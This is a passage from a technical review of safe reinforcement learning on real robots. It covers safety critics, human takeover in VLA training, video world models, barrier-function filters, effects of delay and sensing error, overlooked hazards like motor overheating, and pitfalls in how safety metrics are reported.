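If a reward critic's predictions are wrong, the policy learns slowly or learns the wrong thing, but each new step provides a reward that helps to correct the critic. An error in a safety critic, by contrast, can let the robot fall, and a critic that learns only from violations can be corrected only by such failures. The drop from 0.2 to 0.007 therefore does not show how accurately a safety critic would predict falls after transfer.

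*SLowRL* reports that learning the safe region purely in simulation was often ineffective because the learned boundaries did not match the real robot's contact with the ground. It gives no error rate, and the researchers set the boundaries by hand instead. Smith and colleagues' reset policy, by contrast, transferred perfectly. A recovery movement that works from many poses may transfer more easily than the exact point at which it must begin.

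### Repairing the safety boundary

*Shield-Loco* (2026) notes that learned safety filters for walking robots remain vulnerable in situations outside their training data. Several remedies exist, but each has a weakness.

The simplest protection is a safety margin. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) used simulation to choose a margin of 0.73 m around the obstacles that a quadruped detects, aiming for a safety rate of 85% in new environments. With that margin, two chairs less than 1.46 m apart would appear to block the way in a single detection, so the method combines detections over time to recover free space. A fixed margin also doesn't account for speed. On the slippery floor, an extra 10 cm is enough to protect the cart at 1 m/s, but at 2 m/s it needs an extra 33 cm.

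Recalibrating on real data can be easy if the error comes from one known quantity. The engineer can test the cart by braking from 0.5 m/s far from any wall. If it takes 8.3 cm to stop instead of the predicted 6.3 cm, its deceleration is 1.5 m/s², and the engineer can correct the boundary for every speed without a crash. A neural critic has no single number to correct. When Li retrained a humanoid's camera-based filter on real trajectories, collisions became less frequent but did not stop. Because collision counts reflect the whole system, they don't isolate the critic's error.

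Updating the critic while the robot learns can account for later changes, such as wear. A worst-margin critic can even learn from a stop that ends closer to the wall than predicted. But correcting an underestimated risk may take a crash, and an overestimated risk can persist because the filter keeps the robot away from the states that would provide the correcting data.

Hand-set limits avoid the critic's errors because an engineer can base them on tilt, height or distance and test them on the actual robot. Yang and colleagues' quadruped needed such tuning before its safe training runs could begin. But the recovery policy must still work from the chosen limit, and a limit that suits one situation can fail in another. If the cart always starts braking 0.5 m from the wall, it can stop from 1 m/s on any floor that allows a deceleration of at least 1 m/s². From 2 m/s, it would need 4 m/s², more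 than twice what the slippery floor allows.

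## How large manipulation models are trained on real robots

Nobody can write a short list of safe limits for an arm that folds laundry or makes coffee. Researchers increasingly give these tasks to *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model combines an image-and-text network of 4 billion parameters with a smaller network that outputs joint angles and gripper commands 50 times a second. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of data, mostly human demonstrations on many tasks and robots.

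A model that only imitates is limited by the quality of its demonstrations, and small errors can lead it into situations that no demonstration covered. Reinforcement learning on the robot can fix both problems, but the robot then has to practise with a policy that still makes mistakes. Researchers usually limit the damage in four ways: they use demonstrations to give the policy a sensible starting point, have a person take over when something is about to go wrong, learn only small corrections to a pretrained policy, and use a compliant controller to limit contact forces. None of these methods sets a safety budget or measures a constraint cost.

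### HIL-SERL and human takeover

HIL-SERL, which uses a much smaller network than a VLA, established a training procedure in 2024 that later methods followed. According to *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, an operator first steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these examples learns to recognise a completed task, and its output provides the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

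During practice, the operator can take control at any step with a SpaceMouse, a small 3D joystick. The system stores the corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, and each update draws equally from the two sets. If the demonstration set has 3,000 steps and the experience set has 30,000, the algorithm samples each step in the demonstration set ten times as often, so a few corrections can have a large effect.

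The arms succeeded in every test trial across 12 tasks, including inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six hours. Policies trained only by imitation, on the same amount of human data, succeeded about half the time.

The operator intervened often at first and less as the policy improved. Brief corrections worked best. Long takeovers that finished the task made the algorithm overestimate future rewards, which could destabilise training.

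The operator acts as both a safety critic and a recovery policy, and can recognise dangers that nobody thought to define. But people react slowly. If an operator needs half a second to react, a cart moving at 1 m/s travels 0.5 m before it starts braking and another 0.25 m before it stops. So the operator must notice the danger while the cart is at least 0.75 m from the wall.

In one task, the arm had to whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Real-time corrections were impractical, so the researchers relied on 30 demonstrations instead. For such fast tasks, the policy also commanded forces directly, without the clipped target position that limits contact force in the assembly tasks.

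The main results cover success, speed and training time, not collisions or damage. The best evidence of gentle handling is that a computer started up after the robot assembled parts of its motherboard. This shows the parts still worked, but not how many hard contacts occurred during training.

### Learning in batches with π\*0.6

Physical Intelligence extended this approach to a full VLA with a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert monitors some attempts and takes over when necessary, while others run unmonitored.

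A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The method then calculates the *advantage* of an action, which measures whether the robot progressed faster than expected over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the predicted future reward from observation $o_t$. Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The advantage is $-50-30+100=20$, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. During training, the VLA receives the words "Advantage: positive" with actions whose advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" with the rest. When it runs with the positive label, it is more likely to produce the better actions.

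This reward measures success and speed, so an action can still get a positive label if the arm brushes against an obstacle without slowing down or failing.

On the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One trained policy made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Amin and colleagues evaluate throughput and success rate, neither of which measures safety separately. For example, an espresso attempt counts as a failure whether the robot spills the coffee or takes longer than 200 seconds.

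They also describe the limits of human corrections. A person taking over disrupts the robot's motion, and even experts are inconsistent and cannot easily improve details such as overall speed. Corrections are most useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot how to recover.

The policy stays fixed while the robot collects a batch of attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this lets engineers check each new version between batches. HIL-SERL, by contrast, sends updated policies to the robot throughout training.

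### Small corrections to a frozen model

Another approach leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small network to correct its actions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, use this in FIND, a system that lets a Franka arm practise with little human help. Its corrected action is

$$a=\mathrm{clip}\big(a_{\text{VLA}}+\alpha\,\Delta a\big)$$

The learned correction is $\Delta a$, and $\alpha$ limits its size. Corrections start at zero, so the robot initially behaves like the pretrained policy. The robot uses a correction only if a critic predicts that it will increase the reward by more than a threshold. This check protects task performance, but the critic does not predict collisions.

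FIND also reduces the need for resets. Its eight tasks form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, a vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene. The system then picks one at random, favouring those with low recent success rates. The vision-language model also classifies each attempt as a success or failure by comparing images from before and after it.

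Over five training runs, the average success rate in tests judged by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour practice session, the arm made 456 attempts and needed a person to rearrange the scene 30 times. In 21 cases it had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it could not separate objects, and in two an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

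Fang and colleagues count an intervention only when practice cannot continue without one, so a hard collision that leaves the objects usable would not count. They do not report collisions, contact forces or damage.

Other studies from 2026 also report large gains with little practice or supervision:

- *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a small network to edit a VLA's actions. With at most ten minutes of practice data, average success rose from 42% to 97% without human intervention during training.
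- *FORCE* (2026) first calibrates its predictions of future reward and then improves the VLA through practice. It reached nearly 100% success on several tasks without human intervention.
- *BEE* (2026) learns from human corrections how strictly to limit each direction of motion. If people always correct the gripper's height in the same way but vary its sideways position, the policy has more freedom to explore sideways. The method averaged 91.2% success over three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two alternatives. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

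*ReF-HIL* (2026) compares newer methods with HIL-SERL on five real tasks and measures how much human intervention each method needs. The amount of intervention is only an indirect measure of safety, because an operator may step in either to prevent a collision or to save time. Collisions can also happen in runs without any interventions.

Even if each correction is limited, the corrections can add up to a large change in the whole motion, because the VLA chooses its next action from wherever the last correction left the gripper. Its demonstrations may never have covered that position.

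### Practising in a learned video model

A VLA can also practise in a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses one that generates video, so the policy can make mistakes without touching anything. It works as follows:

1. The VLA receives an image and an instruction and proposes eight steps of motion. The video model generates the eight frames that should follow, and the VLA continues from the last one. The system produces 16 imagined attempts from the same starting image.
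2. A classifier checks each frame for task success. A separate network, the safety head, predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. Its inputs are the video model's internal representation of the scene and the proposed motion.
3. The system averages the 16 highest contact probabilities in an attempt to get its safety cost $c_i$. The reward $r_i$ is the average success score.
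4. The update favours attempts with above-average rewards and below-average costs:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\eta\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

The bars and $\sigma$ terms denote the mean and standard deviation over the 16 attempts. The weight $\eta$ is a Lagrange multiplier for a cost budget of 0.2.

The researchers trained the safety head on 1,500 runs per group of tasks, recorded in a conventional simulator. Half of these runs contained collisions. To adapt the system to real Franka arms, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and did not need to record any real collisions.

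The budget still allows some contact. If the safety head predicts contact with probability 1 for three steps and 0 for the rest, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19. The researchers acknowledge that meeting this budget in the video model does not prove that the robot will meet a safety constraint in the real world.

They tested the finished policies on five real tasks with a box in the arm's path, using ten trials per task:

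| Method | Task completed | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 20% | 10% |
| WoVR: video model without a safety constraint | 66% | 22% |
| SafeVLA: safety constraint without a video model | 40% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | 76% | 70% |

WoVR more than tripled the starting policy's success rate, but the arm touched the box in two-thirds of the successful trials. A policy trained only for task success can therefore still collide often.

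SafeDojo's advantage was smaller in simulation. With obstacles placed as in training, it completed 53.25% of attempts without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. With obstacles in new positions, the rates were almost equal, at 49.62% for SafeDojo and 49.50% for SafeVLA.

### When the video model is wrong

If the video model wrongly shows the gripper clearing a cup, the policy may learn that path and knock over the real cup. Because policies can exploit such errors, *Physical AI* concludes that world models cannot replace independent safety mechanisms.

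Errors can also accumulate, because an imagined attempt of 240 steps takes 30 consecutive eight-step predictions. *SafeDojo* lists this as a limitation, along with contact labels that do not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

These problems may not show up in accuracy figures. In tests on imagined data, SafeDojo's safety head scored between 91% and 97% on AUROC, the probability that the network assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen unsafe example than to a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would score 50%.

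*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) shows in simulation that a safety critic can score highly by recognising dangerous states, even if it is barely better than chance at choosing a safe motion. Several critics compared 16 possible half-second motions from the same state. Across all states, the best scored 86%, but so did a critic that received no information about the proposed motion. Within a single state, the critics that did receive it scored only 55% to 56%. SafeDojo's safety head may rank attempts better because it compares longer ones, which can differ more, but its published accuracy figures do not show whether it does.

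Small errors in object position also reduced safety. Bolla built a filter that tried out each motion in an exact copy of the simulator and chose the safest. When the objects in the copy were typically about 3 mm out of place, the filter lost 70% of its safety benefit on one benchmark and 34% on another. This was partly because the definition of safety was strict and counted moving the wrong object by more than 5 mm as a violation.

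### Run-time filters for VLAs

A filter can instead check the VLA's actions while the robot runs. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, use a control barrier function that a computer builds continuously from depth measurements. Cameras and laser scanners mark which parts of the workspace are occupied. The computer then solves Poisson's equation in the free space:

$$\nabla^2 h=f,\qquad f<0,\qquad h=0\ \text{on every obstacle surface}$$

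The solution $h$ is positive in free space and falls smoothly to zero at the obstacles. For two flat walls 40 cm apart and $f=-2$, the solution is $h=x(0.4-x)$, where $x$ is the distance in metres from one wall. With $\alpha=5$ per second, the barrier condition lets the gripper approach that wall at up to 29 cm/s from 5 cm away and up to 5 cm/s from 1 cm away.

The filter applies this condition to points all over the arm and any object it holds. To save time, the filter uses a 3 cm grid for the whole workspace and a 1 cm grid near the task. One update takes about 9 ms, compared with 262 ms for a 1 cm grid everywhere.

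In 1,600 simulated episodes on the SafeLIBERO benchmark, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%. When the filter ignored held objects, only 76.7% of episodes were free of collisions. An earlier filter that protects only the gripper avoided collisions in 73.0% of episodes, but its task success rate was higher, at 68.1%. The two filters had similar rates of task success without a collision.

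Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real Franka arm with a VLA trained to put a banana in a bowl. The training demonstrations contained no obstacles, yet the arm avoided clutter, a person and a moving ball. They showed individual runs and did not measure a collision rate. The filter can still fail if the sensors miss an obstacle, an object slips in the gripper, or an obstacle moves faster than the system can respond.

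Some filters locate obstacles only once, at the start. The method in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks all objects, uses the VLA's internal attention to identify the target, and treats everything else as an obstacle. In simulations with moving obstacles, the average collision rate was 71% with a fixed obstacle estimate and 27% with this method. The method protects only the gripper, not the rest of the arm.

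*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned risk predictor and returns the arm to an earlier safe position when it predicts danger. The vision-language-action (VLA) model then tries again and may choose a different motion. On three real tasks with 25 runs each, this reduced hazards by about 78% with little change in task success. The system checks only about once a second whether to go back, and it cannot undo a spill or a broken cup.

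All three studies tested their filters on finished policies. None used its filter to protect a VLA during reinforcement learning on a real robot. Doing so would require a way to learn from corrected actions, such as Recovery RL's relabelling. VLPSA also requires a list of the objects the arm may touch, which would change with every task in a system like FIND.

### Is a watching person enough?

The case for human supervision and a good starting policy is that they already work. Robots trained with HIL-SERL learned delicate assembly tasks in a few hours, and VLAs can now improve with minutes of practice. An operator can respond to unexpected hazards without a mathematical definition of each one. For short sessions with light objects in a cleared workspace, a formal safety method might prevent few accidents and would take time to set up.

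But a good starting policy can still be unsafe. The unfiltered VLA in the VLPSA tests collided in 77% of episodes when researchers added obstacles. Small corrections to such a policy may preserve its unsafe behavior, particularly if the reward measures only task success.

Human supervision is also hard to scale. FIND needed help about once every 12 minutes. At that rate, ten robots would need help about every 72 seconds, and these requests come only after something has gone wrong. To prevent a collision, someone must already be watching the robot. AutoSERL's geometric rules replace some of this supervision, but they only keep the arm near a demonstrated path and free it when it gets stuck.

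Unattended practice therefore needs automatic protection, but a collision filter alone would not keep it going. Most of FIND's interventions followed a dropped object, and keeping an arm clear of obstacles does not improve its grip.

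## Delays, sensing errors and hazards missing from the constraints

The methods described so far choose actions from measurements that are slightly old and slightly wrong. They also protect only against hazards that an engineer included in the constraints. A better learning algorithm does not remove these problems, because they come from the physical system or the task specification.

### Delay

When the cart is 0.30 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, full braking stops it with 5 cm to spare. Now suppose that 100 ms pass between the measurement and the moment the brakes respond. The cart rolls another 0.10 m in that time, which leaves 0.20 m, and it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. With a delay $\tau$, the controller has to order full braking while

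$$x\ \ge\ v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

which means at 0.35 m or more in this case. The formula assumes that the cart coasts during the delay. If earlier commands are still making it accelerate at 2 m/s², it reaches 1.2 m/s before the brakes respond and needs 0.47 m in total.

In *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021) give typical delays of milliseconds for robots and a few tenths of a second for automated vehicles. Their controller predicts the state at the moment the new command will take effect and applies the barrier condition to that prediction. Moving obstacles are harder to predict than the robot, so the method adds a margin for prediction errors. Molnar and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

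Even a short delay can make a safety filter fail. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) tests barrier filters on a simulated Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, that had to stay within 0.5 m of a fixed point. An ordinary filter kept it within this limit at 40 updates per second, but failed at 20 or with a delay of 30 ms. A stricter condition that allowed for the time between updates and for errors in the estimated state kept the Segway safe.

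The delay can also vary. On the Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues found that the cheaper motors responded one time step late, a delay their simulator did not include. The time between a command and the next sensor reading also depended on how long the computer took to choose an action. A margin tested with a fast computer may therefore be too small with a slow one.

Safe learning on hardware is possible despite delays. Wendl and colleagues' race car had delays in both its actuators and its motion-capture measurements, but its average cost stayed within the budget.

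### Gaps between control steps

A standard barrier function's guarantee assumes that the filter updates the command continuously, but real filters update it at intervals. Suppose the cart's filter runs at 20 Hz with $\alpha$ = 20 per second. At 0.35 m and 1 m/s, it allows the cart to accelerate at 2 m/s². One step later, the cart is 0.2975 m from the wall at 1.1 m/s. It needs 0.3025 m to stop, which is 5 mm more than it has, so it will touch the wall at about 0.14 m/s. A filter running at 40 Hz would recalculate halfway through the step and brake the cart gently in time.

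ATACOM's developers write on Robohub that discrete time steps prevent it from reducing constraint violations to exactly zero, although a higher control frequency makes the violations smaller. They do not consider this a major issue, because real robots have noisy measurements and imperfect actuators anyway.

The violations can also be larger. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, tested a filter that had to stop a real Crazyflie drone from sinking to the floor when its policy set the thrust 5% too low to hover. The filter's safe set was an ellipse that limited the height to between about 0.25 and 2 m and the vertical speed to 0.5 m/s.

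When the drone has no vertical speed, a change in thrust has no immediate effect on this barrier function, so the filter accepts any thrust. The drone then applies that thrust until the next update, 0.167 s later. In the test, the filter's commands jumped rapidly between 14% below and 37% above hovering thrust, and the drone left the safe set. A similar failure occurred in simulation at 1,000 updates per second, so frequent updates do not necessarily prevent it.

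Brunke and colleagues tried three remedies on the drone. It stayed in the safe set when the filter switched to hovering thrust near the problematic states. Rotating the ellipse also worked, because the drone could pass through those states safely. Replacing the ellipse with five straight-line limits led to minor violations of the new, smaller set, but the drone never left the original one. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) instead combines several barrier functions and calculates the longest safe interval between updates.

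### Errors in the estimated state

Robots often have to estimate their position from cameras, joint sensors and wheel rotation. Errors in these estimates are dangerous when they make the robot appear safer than it is. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) simulates such an error on a Segway and calls the result "a false sense of safety".

A *measurement-robust control barrier function* tightens the barrier condition to allow for these errors:

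$$\dot h(\hat s,u)-\big(k_1+k_2\,\|u\|\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(\hat s)$$

Here $\hat s$ is the estimated state. The terms $k_1$ and $k_2$ are proportional to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible error in the estimate. If only the cart's distance from the wall is uncertain, $k_1=\alpha\varepsilon$ and $k_2=0$, which has the same effect as subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the measured distance. Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s and the sensor reads 0.35 m, with an error of up to 5 cm. With $\alpha$ = 10 per second, the filter brakes at half strength, whereas without these terms it would let the cart coast.

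*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the first hardware test of this method. A Segway drove at 1 m/s toward a wall of boxes, with a position limit of 2 m and a camera system to estimate its position. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position exceeded it after 6.7 s. With the robust filter and an error bound of 0.4 m, both positions stayed within the limit. This was a simple demonstration and did not measure how often the filter works. The error bound came from comparing the camera's estimates with more accurate measurements, so it might not hold where the camera performs worse.

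Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found that many robust filters allow more collisions as the state estimation error grows. Others require a single command that is safe for every position the robot might be in, which can leave it stuck in front of an obstacle. For example, if the robot may be slightly left or slightly right of the obstacle's centre, neither steering direction suits both cases.

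Their own filter uses a neural network to choose the extra margin from the estimated state and the error bound. The network first learns to imitate a worst-case calculation. It then trains on simulated runs with a penalty for getting too close to obstacles and another for changing the policy's commands, so it learns to reduce the margin where the robot has room to spare.

In the hardware test, a Unitree Go2 quadruped had to pass two obstacles using only its own position estimate. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and Rober and colleagues shifted its estimated sideways position by another 15 cm. It collided in three of ten trials with an ordinary filter and in none of ten with the learned filter. Ten trials without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about 25%, and the learned margin has no formal guarantee. The researchers also set the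 error bound to cover the errors they knew about, including the 15 cm shift.

### When the measurement disappears

An error bound applies only when there is a measurement. *HumanX* (2026) reports that motion-capture systems occasionally lose track of objects even in good conditions, and do so much more often when the object is close to the robot's hands or torso. The object's position is therefore most likely to be missing when the robot is about to touch it. *HumanX* prepares the policy for these losses by setting the object's measurements to zero during training, more often and for longer when the object is near the robot.

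If a filter keeps using the last measurement when the signal drops out, its delay grows until the signal returns. After 0.2 s without data, a cart coasting at 1 m/s has to begin braking if the last measured distance was less than 0.45 m. One cautious rule is to add the age of the last measurement to $\tau$ in the braking formula, so the cart slows down during a long interruption.

### Hazards that nobody included

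A limit on a robot's tilt can help prevent falls, but the robot can stay within that limit while a motor overheats, a cable wraps around a leg or an object falls off a table. Papers on real robots describe several such cases.

The knee motors of the cheaper Open Ant repeatedly gave overheating warnings. Lupu and colleagues calculated that walking requires about 0.54 N·m at the knee, which is below the 1.4 N·m the motor can briefly supply but above its nominal torque of 0.28 N·m. A cap on peak torque would therefore allow every command and still let the motor overheat. In a stress test with a heavy load that blocked the joints, one knee motor reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about 30 minutes.

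A policy or safety critic also needs relevant measurements to predict overheating. The Open Ant can report motor temperatures, but its standard 24 measurements do not include them. A critic can therefore receive identical measurements from two robots in the same pose even if one is about to shut down.

Heat also affects finished policies. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot with wheels on its legs whose thermal protection stopped it outdoors after one hip motor heated up faster than the others. In a separate comparison at 1 m/s, the temperature reached 84 °C under the manufacturer's controller and the robot stopped after 34 minutes, while under a learned policy the temperature levelled off at around 60 °C. *Berkeley Humanoid* recommends simulating the motors' heat protection during training.

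The Open Ant's reward measured only progress, and the robot sometimes caught its legs in its own power and communication cables. Each time, someone had to pause the experiment and untangle it. The Go2-W's wheels got caught in another robot's wheels, and its motors kept exerting torque until it was free.

**Wear.** A limit on the force of each impact does not account for damage that builds up over thousands of impacts. In one Open Ant learning run, a leg broke, and Lupu and colleagues found a missing screw, which may have changed how the load was distributed. *ROBEL* (2019), which describes low-cost robots for learning research, reports 29 broken motors in about 14,000 hours of training at two sites, or about one every 480 hours. It attributes other faults to vibration from repeated impacts.

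Engineers who know about a hazard can add a constraint for it, but they may not know where to set the limit. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) had a real jumping quadruped learn with an unknown constraint threshold. Their method uses Bayesian optimization and can learn from failed trials even if these produce no usable measurements. It is meant for robots whose failures are undesirable but not catastrophic, so it does not help where even one failure would be unacceptable.

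### When the safe set goes out of date

A constraint that is complete and correct when tested can be wrong a week later. A low battery may reduce the force a motor can supply, and a hot motor may limit its own torque. Suppose either effect reduces the cart's braking from 2 to 1.6 m/s². The table shows how much distance the cart needs with weaker braking alone and with the other problems added.

| Condition | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Distance needed at 2 m/s |
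|---|---|---|
| Full braking, no delay or sensing error | 0.25 m | 1.00 m |
| Sensor error of up to 5 cm | 0.30 m | 1.05 m |
| Braking reduced to 1.6 m/s² | 0.31 m | 1.25 m |
| Delay of 100 ms | 0.35 m | 1.20 m |
| All three together | 0.46 m | 1.50 m |

A margin that covers any one of these problems is too small for all three.

Training can change both the robot and its surroundings. The Open Ant robot wore holes in its feet as it practised, and its steps ground fine dust from the wooden floor, which altered the friction. Lupu and colleagues covered the feet with rubbery socks and see such changes as a reason for robots to keep learning during operation. However, even if the policy adapts to a slippery floor, a safety filter that assumes the old friction will still be wrong.

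In Liu and colleagues' air hockey experiments, uneven air flow made the puck drift more on one side of the table, and the arm learned to compensate. The drift was comparatively harmless because the constraints concerned the arm and the table rather than the puck's motion.

How long a robot can run before its motors get too hot depends on the weather and on what the robot did beforehand. The Go2-W's motors were between 30 and 46 °C at the start of its runs, and the robot usually stops when one reaches about 85 °C. A motor that starts at 46 °C can warm by only about 39 degrees before the robot stops, compared with 55 degrees for one that starts at 30 °C. The air was 7 to 13 °C during the December runs and 25 to 27 °C during preliminary runs in October, so a running time that is safe in winter may be too long in summer.

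An engineer can easily check for some of these changes by repeating the low-speed braking test before each session and measuring the battery voltage and motor temperature throughout. Gradual damage, such as a crack in a leg, may not appear in any of these measurements.

### Why an emergency stop may not be safe

An emergency stop is a good last resort for a slow cart with working brakes. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method, MASE, for assuming that an emergency stop is available in every state, as if the robot could "stop time". Even the cart cannot stop before hitting the wall if it is 0.20 m away and moving towards it at 1 m/s.

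A balancing robot needs its motors to stay upright. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes an experiment in which a real Segway had to stay within 15° of vertical. When someone kicked it, it fell over without the safety filter but stayed upright with it. Cutting the power would have removed the torque that the filter needed to prevent the fall. Without power, a Segway behaves roughly like a pole on a hinge, and if its mass is 0.5 m above the hinge, a lean of 2° grows to 15° in about 0.6 s.

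The same applies to a drone in flight or a humanoid in mid-stride. Heat protection can also act as an unplanned emergency stop, so a missing temperature constraint can lead to a fall even if the robot never exceeded its tilt limit. Standing still can also be unsafe, as when an arm freezes while holding a pan on a hotplate and the pan keeps heating.

For such robots, a safe stop is a controlled manoeuvre. A drone has to land, and a Segway has to lean back to slow down without losing its balance. To lean back, it must first drive its wheels forward relative to its body, which brings them closer to any obstacle ahead. Cosner and colleagues therefore used a backup-based filter whose backup was a balancing controller, simulated one second ahead. The robot must start the manoeuvre while there is still room for it, and it needs working motors, sensors and software to complete it, even though a fault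 in one of these may be the reason for the stop.

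## How safety during training is measured and reported

Papers usually report safety during training as one or two numbers, which rarely cover problems such as overheated motors or worn-out feet. The numbers depend heavily on which events the researchers count, what they divide the count by and when they start counting.

### The measures in use

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
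| Violations per episode | Share of attempts that fail | Length of an episode |
| Violations per hour | Failures over operating time | How much the robot learned in that time |
| Total or average cost | Sum of all constraint costs | Whether one severe event or many mild ones caused it |
| Maximum cost | The worst episode or run | How often bad episodes occur |
| Impact energy | Severity of collisions | What absorbed the energy, and damage without a collision |
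| Interventions | Takeovers by a person or a recovery policy | What would have happened without them |
| Successes per violation | Balance of progress and safety | The number of crashes |

Falls per episode and falls per hour can rank the same robots in opposite order. Suppose one robot falls in 10% of its episodes, which last 10 seconds, and another falls in half of its episodes, which last five minutes. The first robot falls one-fifth as often per episode, but it falls 36 times an hour while the second falls six times.

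The mean cost can be within budget even when one run exceeds it. If three training runs have costs of 0, 0 and 30, the mean is 10, which meets a budget of 15 even though the third run's cost is twice the budget. Vignola and colleagues report maximum cost violations for their simulated tasks, but for the real race car they report the mean cost over three runs and its standard error.

One study measures the safety of its robot car by adding up the kinetic energy lost in collisions. This distinguishes a bump from a crash, but damage also depends on how abruptly the car stops. A 2 kg car moving at 1 m/s has 1 J of kinetic energy. If foam stops it over 5 cm, the average force is 20 N, but if a hard edge stops it within 1 mm, the force is 1,000 N. Nine bumps at 1 m/s also add up to the same total as one crash at 3 m/s, though perhaps only the crash would break anything.

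Takeovers are hard to compare between robots because the same number can mean very different risks. In simulations by Daneshmand and colleagues, 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions on the four-legged Ant ended in a fall. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the rate was more than 40 times lower. The takeover rate also describes the two policies working together, so it doesn't measure how often the task policy would leave the safe region on its own. Nobody can observe that while the recovery policy is active.

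Counting the times a person has to step in can similarly miss falls. Ha and colleagues name falling and leaving the workspace as two main obstacles to unattended training. Their Minitaur robot could stand up by itself, so a run without manual resets may still have included many falls.

A robot that stands still scores perfectly on nearly all of these safety measures, so a fall count means little unless it is reported with the robot's performance. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that the limiting factor in training real robots is the number of falls needed to reach a given reward.

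### Benchmark scores

Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. The robot is a moving point, a simple car or a four-legged machine. Some hazards are solid objects, and others are circles on the floor that the robot must not enter. By default, each time step has a cost of 1 if the robot breaks any constraint and 0 otherwise.

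The benchmark reports the average reward per episode, the average total cost per episode and the *cost rate*, which is the cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate is the most relevant to safe exploration because it includes costs from early in training, when the policy is still poor.

The usual budget is 25 violating steps per 1,000-step episode, so a robot may spend 2.5% of its time in violation and still pass. At that rate, a training run of 10 million steps would include 250,000 violating steps, or about three and a half hours of forbidden contact at 20 commands per second.

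The benchmark *safe-control-gym*, which Yuan, Hall and colleagues introduced in 2021, is closer to control engineering. It simulates a cart-pole and a small quadrotor that must hold a position or follow a path within limits on their states and commands. Users can add disturbances or change physical parameters such as mass. The benchmark measures constraint violations, tracking error, the amount of data a method needs and its robustness to those changes. It also supplies the equations of motion, so users can compare model-based filters and learning methods on the same task.

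Neither score predicts how often a real robot will break. The simulated robots don't wear out, and resetting them takes no effort. Delays and sensor errors appear only if someone adds them. A cost of 1 per step measures how long a violation lasts, not how hard the impact was, so a robot that rests against a vase for a second has a higher cost than one that hits it hard and bounces off.

The units also differ. Vignola and colleagues tested their method on both Safety Gym and the race car, but no formula converts a number of violating steps into joules. Benchmarks are still useful for comparing algorithms under identical conditions, and *safe-control-gym* can show which disturbances cause a method to fail, but estimating the risk for a particular robot requires measurements on that robot.

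### Equal ratios, different numbers of crashes

Thananjeyan and colleagues combine safety and progress in a single number for Recovery RL, using running totals over all of training:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose two robots each attempt a task 200 times:

| | Successes | Crashes | Ran out of time | Ratio |
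|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious robot | 19 | 1 | 180 | 20/2 = 10 |
| Bold robot | 179 | 17 | 4 | 180/18 = 10 |

The two robots have equal ratios, but the bold one crashed 17 times as often as the cautious one. The cautious robot is clearly preferable if each crash requires a day of repairs, but if crashes are harmless, the bold one is better because it completed the task in 90% of its attempts.

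The ratio is also unstable when crashes are rare. One more crash would lower the cautious robot's ratio from 10 to 6.7, and one fewer would double it to 20. The bold robot's ratio would barely change in either case.

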